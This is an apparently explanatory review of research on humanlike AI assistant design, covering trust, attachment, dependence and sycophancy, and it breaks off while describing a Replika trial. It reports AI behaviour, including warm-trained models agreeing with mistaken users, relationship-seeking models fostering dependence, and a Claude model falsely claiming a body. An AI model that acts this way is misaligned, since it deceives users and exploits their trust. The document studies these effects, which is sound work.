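# Humanlike Design in AI Assistants: Misattributed Minds, Dependence and Misplaced Trust

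## What DeepMind's 2024 report argued about humanlike assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer in ordinary language, usually in the first person. Many also have a voice, keep a memory of earlier conversations, or produce sentences about being glad or sorry. Researchers call such features humanlike, or anthropomorphic, design. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. These features invite that response, which occurs in the observer regardless of what is going on in the software.

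Long before current language models, users read understanding and empathy into ELIZA, an early chatbot that gave them little more than superficial cues. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that the company's LaMDA model was conscious, sought legal representation for it and lost his job. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that one in five US adults in 2023 thought some AI systems were already sentient, meaning capable of good and bad experiences.

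Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that humanlike features could harm the people who use assistants. Most of the report's 57 authors were at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so the warning came from a company that builds these products. Chapter 10 covers anthropomorphism, and chapter 11 covers appropriate relationships with assistants. The five people who wrote chapter 10 published a shorter version, *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), the same year at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They kept the argument almost unchanged, though they acknowledged in the abstract that the effects of anthropomorphic AI "are often benign".

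Both versions rely largely on evidence about older technology, including studies of robots and voice assistants, along with interviews and forum posts from users of Replika, an AI companion app. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had done little to evaluate humanlike behaviour in AI models or its effects on users.

### Why people see minds in software

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed three factors to explain why people anthropomorphize in some situations and not in others. First, people know more about people than about anything else, so they use a human being as a model when something unfamiliar starts to act. Second, they want to explain and predict what the thing will do, and attributing beliefs and desires to it is a convenient way to do so. Third, they want company.

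Akbulut and colleagues adopt this account and stress that little of the process is deliberate. It needs a cue to trigger it, but a slight one is enough. The theory also predicts that lonely people will anthropomorphise more. Consistent with this, they cite an experiment in which people whom researchers had made more aware of their own loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human.

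In a separate line of work on behaviour, *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) described laboratory experiments in which experienced computer users still applied social rules to computers. For example, they gave more weight to a computer's praise of another computer than to its praise of itself, as they would with people. Later researchers qualified the finding, saying that people seem to adjust how socially they behave to the cues a particular machine gives them. If so, design choices matter a good deal, because designers can strengthen or weaken those cues.

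### The features, and where they come from

Gabriel and colleagues list 19 humanlike cues in three classes. Self-referential statements describe the assistant itself, and include the use of "I" and claims to an invented past ("I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger"). Relational statements concern the user and the assistant's supposed bond with them, such as "You're my best friend" or a reminder of something the user once mentioned. Outward appearance includes faces, voices, movement and names, such as Alexa, which is a human, female name. Gabriel and colleagues do not claim that every cue is harmful.

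Companies choose some humanlike features, such as a name, a voice, an avatar or a "typing" icon that makes a chat window resemble a conversation with a friend. Other features arise without any such decision, because language models learn from text in which people describe their childhoods and moods. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis by Gros, Li and Yu, who found that a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training sources contained something a machine could not truthfully say, such as that it cried at a film. Further training meant to make a model helpful or harmless can also add humanlike habits as a side effect.

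A developer can easily remove an avatar, but has to find a habit the model has absorbed before correcting it. Developers already train most general assistants to deny being sentient, but this training sometimes fails.

### From a sentence to a harm

The report argues that seeing a mind in an assistant is unlikely to hurt anyone by itself, but can lead to harm through trust or emotional attachment. Humanlike features prompt users to attribute a mind to the assistant, which encourages them to trust it or become attached to it, and this exposes them to harm. The report accepts trust that matches what the system can do. It objects to trust based on a feeling of closeness, because that feeling doesn't indicate whether the system is reliable.

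The chapter gives "I feel lonely when you're not around" as an example of a relational statement. Suppose a companion app displays it to a user who has been away for two days. The user may conclude that the app felt lonely all that time because they were gone. They would then be attributing experience (emotion, consciousness) to the app, as distinct from intelligence. A person who believes the statement has a reason to feel wanted and grow fond of the app, and perhaps to trust it, since they may think that something that misses them would not mislead them. Possible harms include checking in late at night so as not to leave the app alone, or telling it things meant for a close friend.

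Each of these steps can fail. The user may read the sentence as fiction. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) calls such attributions "ironic", meaning that people make them in play, as they do with characters in a novel, and would not stand by them if asked. A user may also believe the sentence but feel little, or become attached and benefit from it. Experiments and trials are needed to find out how often each step holds.

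Attachment might also form without any false belief, since Nass's subjects behaved socially towards machines that they knew to be machines. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in their review of the field, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, allow for this with the concept of "sociomorphing", in which people respond socially to things they do not take to be humanlike. Correcting a user's beliefs would do little to remedy an attachment that did not depend on them.

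### Five near-term harms and three distant ones

Akbulut and colleagues name five harms that they regard as observed or likely.

- **Loss of privacy.** A user at ease with an assistant discloses more, and a warm or reciprocal reply draws out more again. The confidence goes to a company, and the user may be unable to take it back.
- **Manipulation and coercion.** An attached user may adopt the views a companion expresses, or hand decisions over to it. A third party could exploit the same bond for gain.
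- **Overreliance.** People who credit an assistant with emotional skill may bring it a mental-health crisis. It can imitate a professional's care most of the time and then fail at a bad moment. The same goes for medical, legal or financial advice.
- **Violated expectations.** Someone who has come to treat an assistant as a friend or partner can feel betrayed when it produces something cold or nonsensical.
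- **False responsibility.** A user who takes the assistant's expressed feelings as real may feel guilty for neglecting it, and spend time and effort on needs that do not exist.

There is direct testimony for the last of these, though it sounds the least plausible. Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from Replika's forum on Reddit and found users who felt obliged to look after the chatbot, sometimes putting it before themselves. Freire and colleagues point out that because people chose to post, the posts show that this happens but not how common it is.

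The chapter describes three larger harms but acknowledges that they are hypothetical and cannot guide development on their own. People might come to prefer undemanding machines to other people and lose social ties. Assistants that always agree might leave users with separate and increasingly narrow sets of beliefs. Many people who replaced company with software might be left unsatisfied.

### Autonomy without a manipulator

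Several of the five harms involve a loss of autonomy, which Gabriel and colleagues define as the capacity for self-governance, meaning the ability to act on one's own motives without undue outside pressure. They connect it to the medical standard for valid consent, which requires that a patient have the capacity to decide, know the relevant facts and choose free of control by others. Emotional dependence particularly threatens free choice. A user who finds it nearly impossible to part with an assistant hardly feels able to refuse whatever keeps the relationship going, such as a more expensive subscription.

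People anthropomorphise largely without choosing to, so a user can become dependent on an assistant even if its developers never intended it. That dependence still limits the user's ability to make free and informed decisions. Friends and partners also depend on one another, often unequally, but the report argues that the imbalance is greater with an assistant, which it describes as having no will or emotions that a user's anger or disappointment could affect.

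Freire and colleagues credit Marchegiani with another argument for the same conclusion. On this account, conversations with AI systems are likely to undermine users' autonomy because they are likely to give users false beliefs about the systems' human attributes. Such beliefs undermine autonomy by disconnecting what people do from what they intend. For example, someone who stays up to comfort an assistant intends to comfort somebody, and fails to do so if nobody is there.

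This argument seems incomplete, because a false belief about a train timetable can also make an action fail to achieve its purpose, and few people would call that a loss of self-governance. It probably needs something further, such as a belief that the user cannot easily give up, or a company that profits from it. The argument from dependence does not have this gap, and it does not require the user to believe anything false.

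Gabriel and colleagues single out lonely people as especially at risk, and also mention children, older people and users in a crisis with no other support. For loneliness they cite studies of anthropomorphism itself, but for children and older people they cite studies of other problems with AI, such as harmful content or depersonalised care, and suggest that humanlike design could make these worse. In a footnote they say they have no clear concept of vulnerability in relationships with assistants and hope evaluations will help to supply one.

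### Are the attributions mistaken?

Akbulut and colleagues assume that an assistant has no feelings to hurt. They call such systems "ultimately unfeeling" and spend little time defending the claim. The main conceptual objection is that people may sometimes be right when they attribute feelings to an assistant.

Shevlin sets consciousness aside and asks whether language models have even the modest states of everyday psychology, such as beliefs and desires. Shevlin thinks the common argument that they are mindless, because predicting the next word explains everything they do, would apply equally to brains. Any complex information-processing system can be described at several levels, and a full account of its mechanism does not rule out a psychological one. A milder view is that the model plays a role, so users may speak of its beliefs as they would of Hamlet's. But Hamlet is played by an actor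 with real intentions, and it is hard to say what takes the actor's place in a language model that pursues goals and takes in new information.

Shevlin is therefore drawn to the view that models are "minimal cognitive agents", with limited and graded states resembling belief and desire. This view depends on a distinction between shallow and deep states. People ascribe shallow states, such as belief, because of stable patterns of behaviour, whatever produces them. Deep states, such as pain or nausea, depend on particular bodily or neural machinery that a language model is unlikely to have. A model's own reports of feeling are poor evidence either way, because a system trained on human writing would produce them whether or not it felt anything. In a trial at Anthropic, a Claude model running a vending business said it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie".

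So an assistant's "I think your train leaves at six" might be close enough to true, while "I feel lonely when you're not around" probably isn't. Shevlin suggests a similar design rule that would let assistants say they have beliefs, but not emotions or bodily sensations.

Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that current systems have the intentions people attribute to them. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They and Shevlin disagree partly over the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that the best way to predict a chess program's moves is to suppose that it wants to protect its queen. Freire and colleagues treat this as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the program's nature. Shevlin replies that Dennett thought the strategy worked because it picks out real patterns in the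 world.

Experts agree more about whether AI is conscious now than about whether it will be in the future. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 82% of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems were conscious. In a more recent survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 70% chance that it would exist by 2100.

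People can also attribute too little mind to an assistant. Someone who refuses to think of it as having goals may predict its behaviour badly, and if a system did have welfare, ignoring it would be a moral error. Companies disagree about how seriously to take that possibility. Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

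The objection applies to some of the chapter's harms much more than to others. If assistants had real needs, a user's sense of responsibility for them would not be false. But the company receives a user's private data whether or not the model has beliefs, and dependence can narrow the user's choices either way. The case against a sentence like the one about loneliness also holds on Shevlin's account, because the system probably lacks the deep state that the sentence describes.

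### The studies and remedies the authors asked for

Akbulut and colleagues wanted developers to justify each humanlike feature by weighing its benefits against the likelihood and severity of harm, but admitted that no standard method for doing so exists. They proposed gathering evidence through questionnaires, interviews and sessions in which people think aloud while using an assistant. They warned that users may not notice their own overreliance, so researchers should also observe people making realistic decisions. They also called for studies that follow users over time and others that identify who is more susceptible.

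DeepMind's 2024 report first recommends that assistants make clear they are AI. It cites an experiment in which labelling health messages as AI-generated made readers less willing to endorse them. The experiment tested persuasion by a single message, so its result may not apply to someone who has used an assistant daily for months. The report also suggests testing assistants in a closed setting before release, giving users in distress a way to reach human professionals, and adding small obstacles that make people think before accepting advice, such as a delay before the advice appears. It recommends that developers who have to change an assistant after release explain the change and involve users, because Replika users were distressed when their companions turned cold.

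In chapter 11, Gabriel and colleagues went further and argued that developers should not design assistants to create emotional dependence, for instance through messages implying that the AI missed the user. They wanted this rule to be strictest for children and lonely people. They suggested therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with distance, as a possible template. They also asked for tests of emotional dependence, but they described it only loosely, as finding it hard or impossible to part with the technology, and offered no scale for measuring it.

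## Short experiments on attributed minds and trust

Researchers need a way to count humanlike features before they can test how those features affect people. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues built one, AnthroBench, in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025). Three of them had also written the DeepMind report's chapter on anthropomorphism. AnthroBench covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building, which includes showing empathy and validating the user's feelings.

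To draw these behaviours out, they wrote 120 casual questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, adapted each question to eight situations, from chatting with a friend to planning a trip, which gave 960 opening prompts. The same model then played the user until the assistant under test had replied five times. Three AI judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present when at least two judges detected it. The fourteenth behaviour, the use of first-person pronouns, was measured by counting them.

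For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the assistant's first reply. Most safety tests would have missed these because they stop at one reply. A humanlike reply also made another more likely to follow.

The scores are out of date, because the four models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) all date from 2024. The models had similar profiles. Only first-person pronouns and validation appeared in more than half of every model's messages, and conversations about friendship contained the most humanlike behaviour. The code is public, so anyone can run the test on newer models.

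To test whether these counts reflect how humanlike people find a model, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version was instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. The first averaged 4 on a five-point scale of humanlikeness, and the second 3.25. Because the versions differed in many behaviours at once, the experiment cannot show which behaviours caused the difference in ratings.

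### Does humanlike design raise trust?

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) also examined how humanlike design affects trust. Their study at Google Research included 3,500 people in ten countries.

In the first study, 1,100 people talked to GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it conscious. But when they explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% the speed of the replies. People who rated it conscious on the five-point scale may have meant little more than that it seemed alert.

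In the second study, 2,400 people in six countries each talked to one of four versions of the chatbot. The researchers varied its presentation and sociability in a two-by-two design, which let them measure the effect of each change alone and of both together. The humanlike versions had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of their replies, while the machinelike versions had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. The sociable versions showed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to facts and the task.

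On a five-point scale, the version that was humanlike in both respects scored 0.386 points higher for humanlikeness than the version that was humanlike in neither. Each change alone added about 0.2 points. Ratings of warmth, personality and feelings also rose, but ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not measurably change.

The researchers then measured trust with a game. Each person received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to give the chatbot. The chatbot received three times that amount and decided how much to return. People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002, the difference divided by the typical spread between individuals). The study was large enough to rule out a difference of d = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. But people wrote more messages to the humanlike version (d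 = 0.25).

So people attributed somewhat more feeling to the chatbot without trusting it with more money. That counts against the step from attribution to trust in DeepMind's causal chain, at least for a few minutes of small talk. The game is a narrow measure, since a person might doubt that a chatbot will share its points and still believe what it says about medicine. But survey ratings of trust, which included a question about whether the chatbot's information was correct, did not rise overall either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust did not rise because the chatbot seemed no more competent.

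The effects may differ between countries in ways the averages don't show. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more eager to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend, and they reported trusting it more. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but little sociability had the opposite effects. The researchers speculate that people who are used to humanlike machines may be quicker to notice inauthenticity.

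This contrast needs to be replicated before anyone designs products or rules around it. Each version had only about 100 users per country. The country-level analysis, which the researchers call exploratory, involved 108 comparisons (six countries, three versions, six outcomes), and about five of those would look statistically significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere.

### Trust follows attributed intelligence

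Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured trust by whether people took advice. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice in fact came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

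People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often. Those who thought it had a greater capacity for experience took its advice slightly less often, and there was strong evidence that people who thought it more conscious were not more likely to take its advice. Yet they said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A researcher who had asked only about trust would have concluded that people who believe more strongly in machine consciousness also rely more on the machine.

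The quiz also illustrates misplaced trust. Participants' first answers were right 62.7% of the time and the advice was right 62.5% of the time, so the advice was no more accurate than their own answers. Per 1,000 questions, the advice contradicted participants about 386 times, and they switched in about 225 of those cases (58%). Each question had only two possible answers, so every switch either fixed a mistake or created one. Final accuracy was 63.1%, statistically no better than before, which implies that switching fixed about 114 mistakes and created about 111.

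Participants' trust probably rested on what they already thought of ChatGPT. Those who happened to get more accurate advice did not follow it more, and participants did not become less willing to switch as the quiz went on. Their trust was somewhat understandable, because the real ChatGPT might well have better information about populations than they do, and nobody seems to have told them which answers were right.

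Colombatto and colleagues measured people's beliefs without changing them, so they could not show that attributing intelligence to an AI causes people to take its advice. Enthusiasm for AI might cause both. They also point out that attributing emotion to an AI could matter more for advice about a relationship than for a question about Colombia's population.

An experiment can avoid the first problem by changing people's beliefs on purpose. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions.

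A second experiment with 604 people replicated that result and added a task in which participants looked up facts with a model's help. The machine video made them less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers, although it did not measurably change which mental capacities they attributed to models.

### When warmth does raise trust

Some experiments find that people trust a warmer chatbot more. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, talked to a chatbot whose manner kept changing. For about half of them, its warmth and competence each varied between minimal, medium and maximal. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised perceived humanlikeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale and trust by 0.6. The same change in competence raised trust by 2.3 points and had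 no measurable effect on perceived humanlikeness.

For the other half, the researchers varied two kinds of empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot expressed understanding of the user's state of mind. When it appeared to share the user's feelings, people found it more humanlike but no more trustworthy. This fits the quiz result, in which attributed experience was not associated with taking advice.

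Several differences probably explain why warmth raised trust here but not in the ten-country study. Kadambi and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the chatbot but did not observe whether they relied on it. Each person also met nine versions in a row, which makes contrasts easy to notice. Nearly all of the gain in trust came between minimal and medium warmth, so coldness may have lowered trust more than friendliness raised it. Warmth also made the chatbot seem slightly more competent (by about 0.4 points), whereas Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no such change. Friendliness may raise trust mainly when people take it as a sign of ability.

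People who discussed relationships or healthy living with the chatbot rated it 0.7 to 0.8 points more humanlike than people who discussed biology or history did, but they did not trust it more.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied a higher-stakes subject, investment advice, though participants only rated the advice and did not act on it. They randomly varied a chatbot's picture, name and writing style for 1,256 people. A humanlike writing style raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. A photo of a person added about 0.2, and naming the chatbot "David" instead of giving it a code added almost nothing. None of these changes had a measurable direct effect on trust.

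People who found the chatbot more humanlike did trust it more, especially if they knew little about finance. Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism increases trust, which makes advice seem less risky. But they randomized only the chatbot's design, not how humanlike people found it. People who like a chatbot may rate it highly on every scale in the questionnaire, including humanlikeness and trust.

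However, the missing direct effect is weak evidence against them. Even if the whole correlation were causal, the change in writing style would have raised trust in the chatbot's competence by only about 0.06 points, which a study of this size would probably miss. Warmth may well have a small effect on how much people say they trust a chatbot, but neither experiment shows that it changes their behavior. The experiments also leave out people asking for help in a crisis, when overreliance is especially dangerous according to the DeepMind report.

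### Warmer models make more mistakes

Trust can become misplaced without increasing if the system becomes less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether warmth training has this effect on five language models, including GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the AI's replies to be warmer while keeping the content, and trained the models on the rewritten conversations. They compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

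The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, although the abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points. The gap was 8.6 points on medical questions, 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France. Researchers call the tendency to agree with mistaken users sycophancy.

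Warmth itself seems to be responsible. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept nearly all of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

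*Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The caution seems right, because companies do not disclose exactly how they train their assistants' personalities, and other training methods may reduce accuracy less.

Someone who accepted every answer to a hundred medical questions would accept eight or nine more wrong ones from a warm model than from the original, even though their trust had not increased. They might not notice, since the quality of the advice had little effect on people's behaviour in the population quiz. The extra errors are also most common when users are sad and may be least inclined to check.

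### Telling people it is an AI

The DeepMind report's first remedy was for assistants to make clear that they are AI, but this does not stop people from anthropomorphising them. The 68% who found GPT-4o humanlike knew it was a chatbot, and it had instructions not to pretend to be human. Kadambi and colleagues told all their participants that they were talking to an AI, but warmth still made it seem more human.

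However, such statements can affect trust. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write both sides of 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In some, the chatbot mentioned that it was an AI. In others, it behaved like a companion, for instance by claiming a romantic relationship with the user or describing its own past. In a control group, it had no special instructions. The 628 US adults who rated the conversations liked the chatbot less if it had mentioned being an AI, and reported less cognitive trust, meaning willingness to rely on it for information or as a teammate.

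Companion-like behaviour also lowered both ratings. In a second study, with 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, it also made the chatbot seem less humanlike and reduced emotional trust, though all the effects were small. Claims of a relationship with the user tended to have the largest negative effect. These participants read other people's conversations and did not chat themselves. People who have chosen to talk to a chatbot may find it less off-putting when it calls them "my darling".

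Lowering trust helps only if people come to doubt wrong answers more than correct ones. A general statement like "I am an AI" could make people doubt both equally, and Anthis and colleagues did not test whether it helped anyone tell them apart. They also cite earlier studies in which standard disclaimers often had limited effect in real use. The video presenting language models as machines looks more promising, because it reduced reliance specifically on answers that did not make sense. But the video is about five minutes long, and few people would watch it before asking a question.

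Reminders might also hurt people who use a chatbot for company. Kadambi and colleagues cite survey reports that many people with intimate AI relationships felt distress when it became obvious that the system was artificial. If a lonely user already knows that the companion is software, a reminder corrects no false belief and may spoil one of the few comforts they have. A reminder is easier to justify when a user has started to believe that the companion suffers in their absence. A notice shown to everyone at fixed intervals would reach both kinds of user.

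## Trials lasting weeks on attachment and dependence

Short experiments can measure trust, as in the game where making a chatbot humanlike did not lead people to entrust more money to it. They reveal much less about attachment, because someone who has talked to a chatbot for four minutes may like it but has not had time to grow bored of it or miss it.

Three trials published in 2025 randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to no chatbot, for three or four weeks. Random assignment avoids a problem with studying people who already use chatbots heavily. Lonely people may be more likely to become heavy users, so it would be hard to tell whether the chatbot had made them lonely.

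### Setting a dose of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the three trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

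All participants used the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how relationship-seeking it was, meaning how far it acted to build a bond with the user. A relationship-seeking reply might include humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience, or signs of personal investment in the user.

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the model was. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply in each pair, and used them to train another list of numbers, the vector. Adding the vector to the model's own numbers partway through processing makes relationship-seeking replies more likely and relationship-avoiding replies less likely. Adding the whole vector gives a dose of +1,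 adding half gives +0.5, and subtracting the whole vector gives −1, which produces a cold, formal model. At zero, the model behaves as usual.

The trial used steering rather than simpler written instructions to make the model warm, because users can get a model to abandon an instruction. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner halfway through, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points. The model at a steering dose of zero was also easy to redirect, so the main analysis compares the two positive doses (+0.5 and +1) with the two negative ones.

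The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. Some of the effects below may come from the model agreeing with people more.

### Liking fades and wanting grows

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure people get from something, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but smokers, for example, can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after each conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

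In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and half from people coming to like the relationship-avoiding ones more.

Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose in every group. It rose faster in the relationship-seeking groups, mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. Over the month, it averaged 6.04 points higher in those groups. People felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and this decline was also steeper with the relationship-seeking versions.

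| Outcome (scale of 0 to 100) | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Sad when the week's conversations end | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
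| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at the moderate dose of warmth (+0.5), and the full dose put some people off.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. These participants had reported much more sadness at parting than the others (66 points against 36). But goodbyes were also common at the coldest setting, so participants did not say goodbye significantly more often to relationship-seeking versions overall. The effect of warmth is therefore clearer in participants' reports than in their behaviour.

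Memory, which the DeepMind report also treated as a humanlike feature, made only a small difference. Half the participants had an AI that remembered earlier conversations. They noticed this and saw the AI as slightly more like a friend, by about 3 points, but did not find it more engaging or likeable.

### A month of conversation did not improve wellbeing

Relationship-seeking versions left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, the dose had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and social contact). The estimates were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, with narrow margins of error, so any average benefit or harm over the month was probably tiny.

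Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and the other half to debate UK policy. At the end of the month, the first group had slightly worse emotional health than the second (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one session, those who talked about policy seemed to improve, while those who talked about their feelings stayed the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere. This is tentative, because people were not randomly assigned to have one session or a month of them.

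The month of use also changed what people believed about AI in general. Those who had used relationship-seeking versions scored 4.93 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious, has emotions and can feel pain or pleasure, though most participants still thought it was not conscious. A single session made no measurable difference (0.88 points), which fits the earlier finding that a few minutes with a humanlike chatbot did not change ratings of its consciousness. However, the people who had one session answered these questions about a month later, so a small change could have worn off.

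The trial is good evidence that humanlike design leads people to attribute minds to assistants, which is the first step in DeepMind's argument. Belief in AI consciousness and sadness at parting both rose, but the trial cannot show that one caused the other.

### One more person in every 23

Averages could hide a minority who respond badly, so Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. For 23% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, a pattern the researchers call a dependency profile.

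They report the effect of relationship-seeking on this profile as a "number needed to harm" of 23, a measure from epidemiology. It means that if 23 people used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more of them would show the profile. The reported odds imply that the share of people with the profile rises from roughly 21% to 25%.

Many people who use AI for company both talk about their feelings and get warm replies. Roughly 27% of people who had both experienced the harmful outcome, compared with roughly 18% of people who debated policy with a cold model. This is a number needed to harm of 11.

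"Harm" is a strong word for this profile, which is not a diagnosis. A person fits it if their enjoyment fell and their sadness rose, however small the changes. Ratings of the warm versions started higher and so had further to fall, and sadness rose mostly because the study was ending. Some people with the profile may have been finishing a pleasant activity that was no longer new.

The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase in risk. The result for relationship-seeking alone (p = 0.025) would be borderline in an ordinary two-sided test, while the combined result (p = 0.002) is much firmer. All of these results come from one open model that is far less capable than current assistants. A more capable model might hold people's interest for longer than four weeks.

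### Voice and the problem of chosen time

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a different humanlike feature, voice. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and content. They also varied the conversation topics. The analysis covers the 981 people who completed the study, out of 2,539 recruited.

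After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found less emotional dependence with both voices than with text, and the least with the engaging voice. Their measure of dependence covered distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. The differences were small, but they are the opposite of what would be expected if humanlike cues simply increased dependence. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were more dependent and lonelier, and socialised less.

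Adjusting for time spent makes the comparison between voice and text hard to interpret, because the design affected how long participants chose to talk beyond the minimum. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Someone who spent six minutes a day was therefore typical of the engaging voice group but unusually keen for a text user. Comparing the two could make voice look protective only because the text user was more prone to dependence from the start.

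Adjusting for time spent also excludes from the estimate one of the main ways voice could do harm. If an engaging voice keeps people talking longer, and longer use increases dependence, the extra time is part of the voice's effect. A company deciding whether to add a voice needs to know the total effect, including that of any extra use.

Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, so their analysis would largely miss any effect that appeared in the first week and then stayed level. They also had no group without a chatbot, so they cannot say whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely.

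The text conversations may also have been more emotional. Automated classifiers labelled 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, against 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, and people disclosed more about themselves in text. People may respond more to what an assistant says than to whether it speaks aloud, even though voice seems more humanlike than text.

### Replika against word games

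In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or, in the control group, play word games such as Wordle. Both groups were asked to do this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 people finished.

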